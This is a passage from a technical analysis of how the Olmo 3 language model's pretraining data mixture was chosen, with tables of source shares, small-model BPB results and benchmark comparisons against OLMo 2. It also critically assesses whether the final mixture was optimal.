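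The 74% saving assumes that the developer needs a new mixture after every change. If the team starts from scratch each time, the final mixture depends only on the last 256 runs, so a developer who waited until the domains were final could get the 12.2% gain with 256 runs, not many more than the 216 needed with reuse. With very few runs, reuse did worse, gaining 9.6% with 76 runs in total, while starting from scratch at the last stage gained 10.8% with 65. Reuse is therefore most helpful to developers who want a good mixture throughout the project, for example to test new filters on realistic data.

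Avoiding the 616 runs also saves little computation compared with training a large model. Measured roughly by parameters times tokens, those runs equal about half of one 1-billion-parameter test run, or 0.1% of the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

The gains were smaller with the repetition cap set for 6 trillion tokens, at 6.9% for reuse and 7.0% for starting again, because the shares of scarce domains can't increase as much in a longer run. These figures are more relevant to Olmo 3, which trained on nearly 6 trillion tokens.

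### The final mixture

Ettinger and colleagues built the Olmo 3 mixture in three rounds. They first chose the weights of web topics and the main sources, then of programming languages, and finally of topics within a large collection of scientific PDFs. The last two columns of the table compare the result with the available data. The passes are averages calculated from the token counts in the report.

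| Source | Natural share | Share in Olmo 3 | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.6 |
| Scientific PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| Code | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.7 |

The mixture strongly favours science, mathematics and software development among web pages, and Python over Java and Markdown within code. Ettinger and colleagues also sorted the pages in each topic by quality, discarded the worst 40% and repeated the best up to seven times, so some pages appear far more often than the average suggests. In their tests with 1-billion-parameter models, combining this step with topic weights worked better than either alone.

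The web corpus was not ready in time for the first round, so the topic weights come from an older one. When balancing the programming languages, Ettinger and colleagues fixed code at 25% of the mixture, nearly four times its final share. The best balance could be different with less code.

On 1-billion-parameter models, the new topic weights lowered BPB by 0.056 on average compared with the natural proportions, though performance worsened on 13 of 54 tasks. Ettinger and colleagues also compared the final mixture with three others, each optimised for a single kind of task. The table gives the BPB of 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens.

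| Mixture | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 1.017 | 0.719 | 0.592 |
| Optimised for question answering | 0.972 | 0.643 | 0.535 |
| Optimised for mathematics | 0.979 | 0.586 | 0.497 |
| Optimised for code | 0.986 | 0.619 | 0.481 |
| Final Olmo 3 mixture | 0.995 | 0.617 | 0.489 |

The final mixture easily beats the natural proportions. The table doesn't quite fit Ettinger and colleagues' explanation that it loses to the specialised mixtures because of trade-offs between goals. The mixture optimised for mathematics is better than the final one on question answering and mathematics and only 0.008 worse on code. The mixture optimised for code is better than the final one on two of the three and nearly tied on the other. A better all-round mixture therefore existed at this size. Building the final mixture in rounds may have made it worse.

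### No comparison at full size

Ettinger and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 5.93 trillion tokens of the final mixture and the 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion. They compared these models only with other published models, not with versions of Olmo 3 trained on other mixtures. The closest comparison is with the institute's previous models, OLMo 2. The scores are percentages. Jeopardy and Natural Questions test factual knowledge.

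| Benchmark | Olmo 3, 7B | OLMo 2, 7B | Olmo 3, 32B | OLMo 2, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 49.1 | 16.3 | 65.8 | 29.4 |
| Mathematics (average of three tests) | 54.7 | 41.7 | 61.9 | 53.9 |
| Jeopardy | 60.4 | 70.8 | 75.3 | 79.1 |
| Natural Questions | 32.6 | 37.4 | 49.0 | 51.4 |

Olmo 3 is much better than OLMo 2 at programming and mathematics but worse at recalling facts, though the loss in recall is smaller at 32 billion parameters. Small models trained on more code showed the same trade-off, but something other than the pretraining mixture could easily be the cause here. Before these tests, Olmo 3 also had a mid-training phase of 100 billion tokens with a lot of synthetic mathematics and code, and its design and data filters differ from those of OLMo 2.

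The controlled comparisons used at most 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. By the same rough measure, pretraining the 7-billion-parameter model took about 400 times as much computation as the largest of those runs, and the 32-billion-parameter model about 1,800 times as much. Both models used the same mixture, although CAMEL's results suggest that a larger model would benefit from more knowledge text. *Olmix* lists tests at larger scales as future work. *Always Learning, Always Mixing* (2026), which uses Olmix as a baseline, trains models of at most 530 million parameters. To check the choice more directly, the institute could train two 7-billion-parameter models, one on the natural proportions and one on the Olmo 3 mixture. Even at a tenth of the full token budget, each would take about 40 times as much computation as the largest test run so far.
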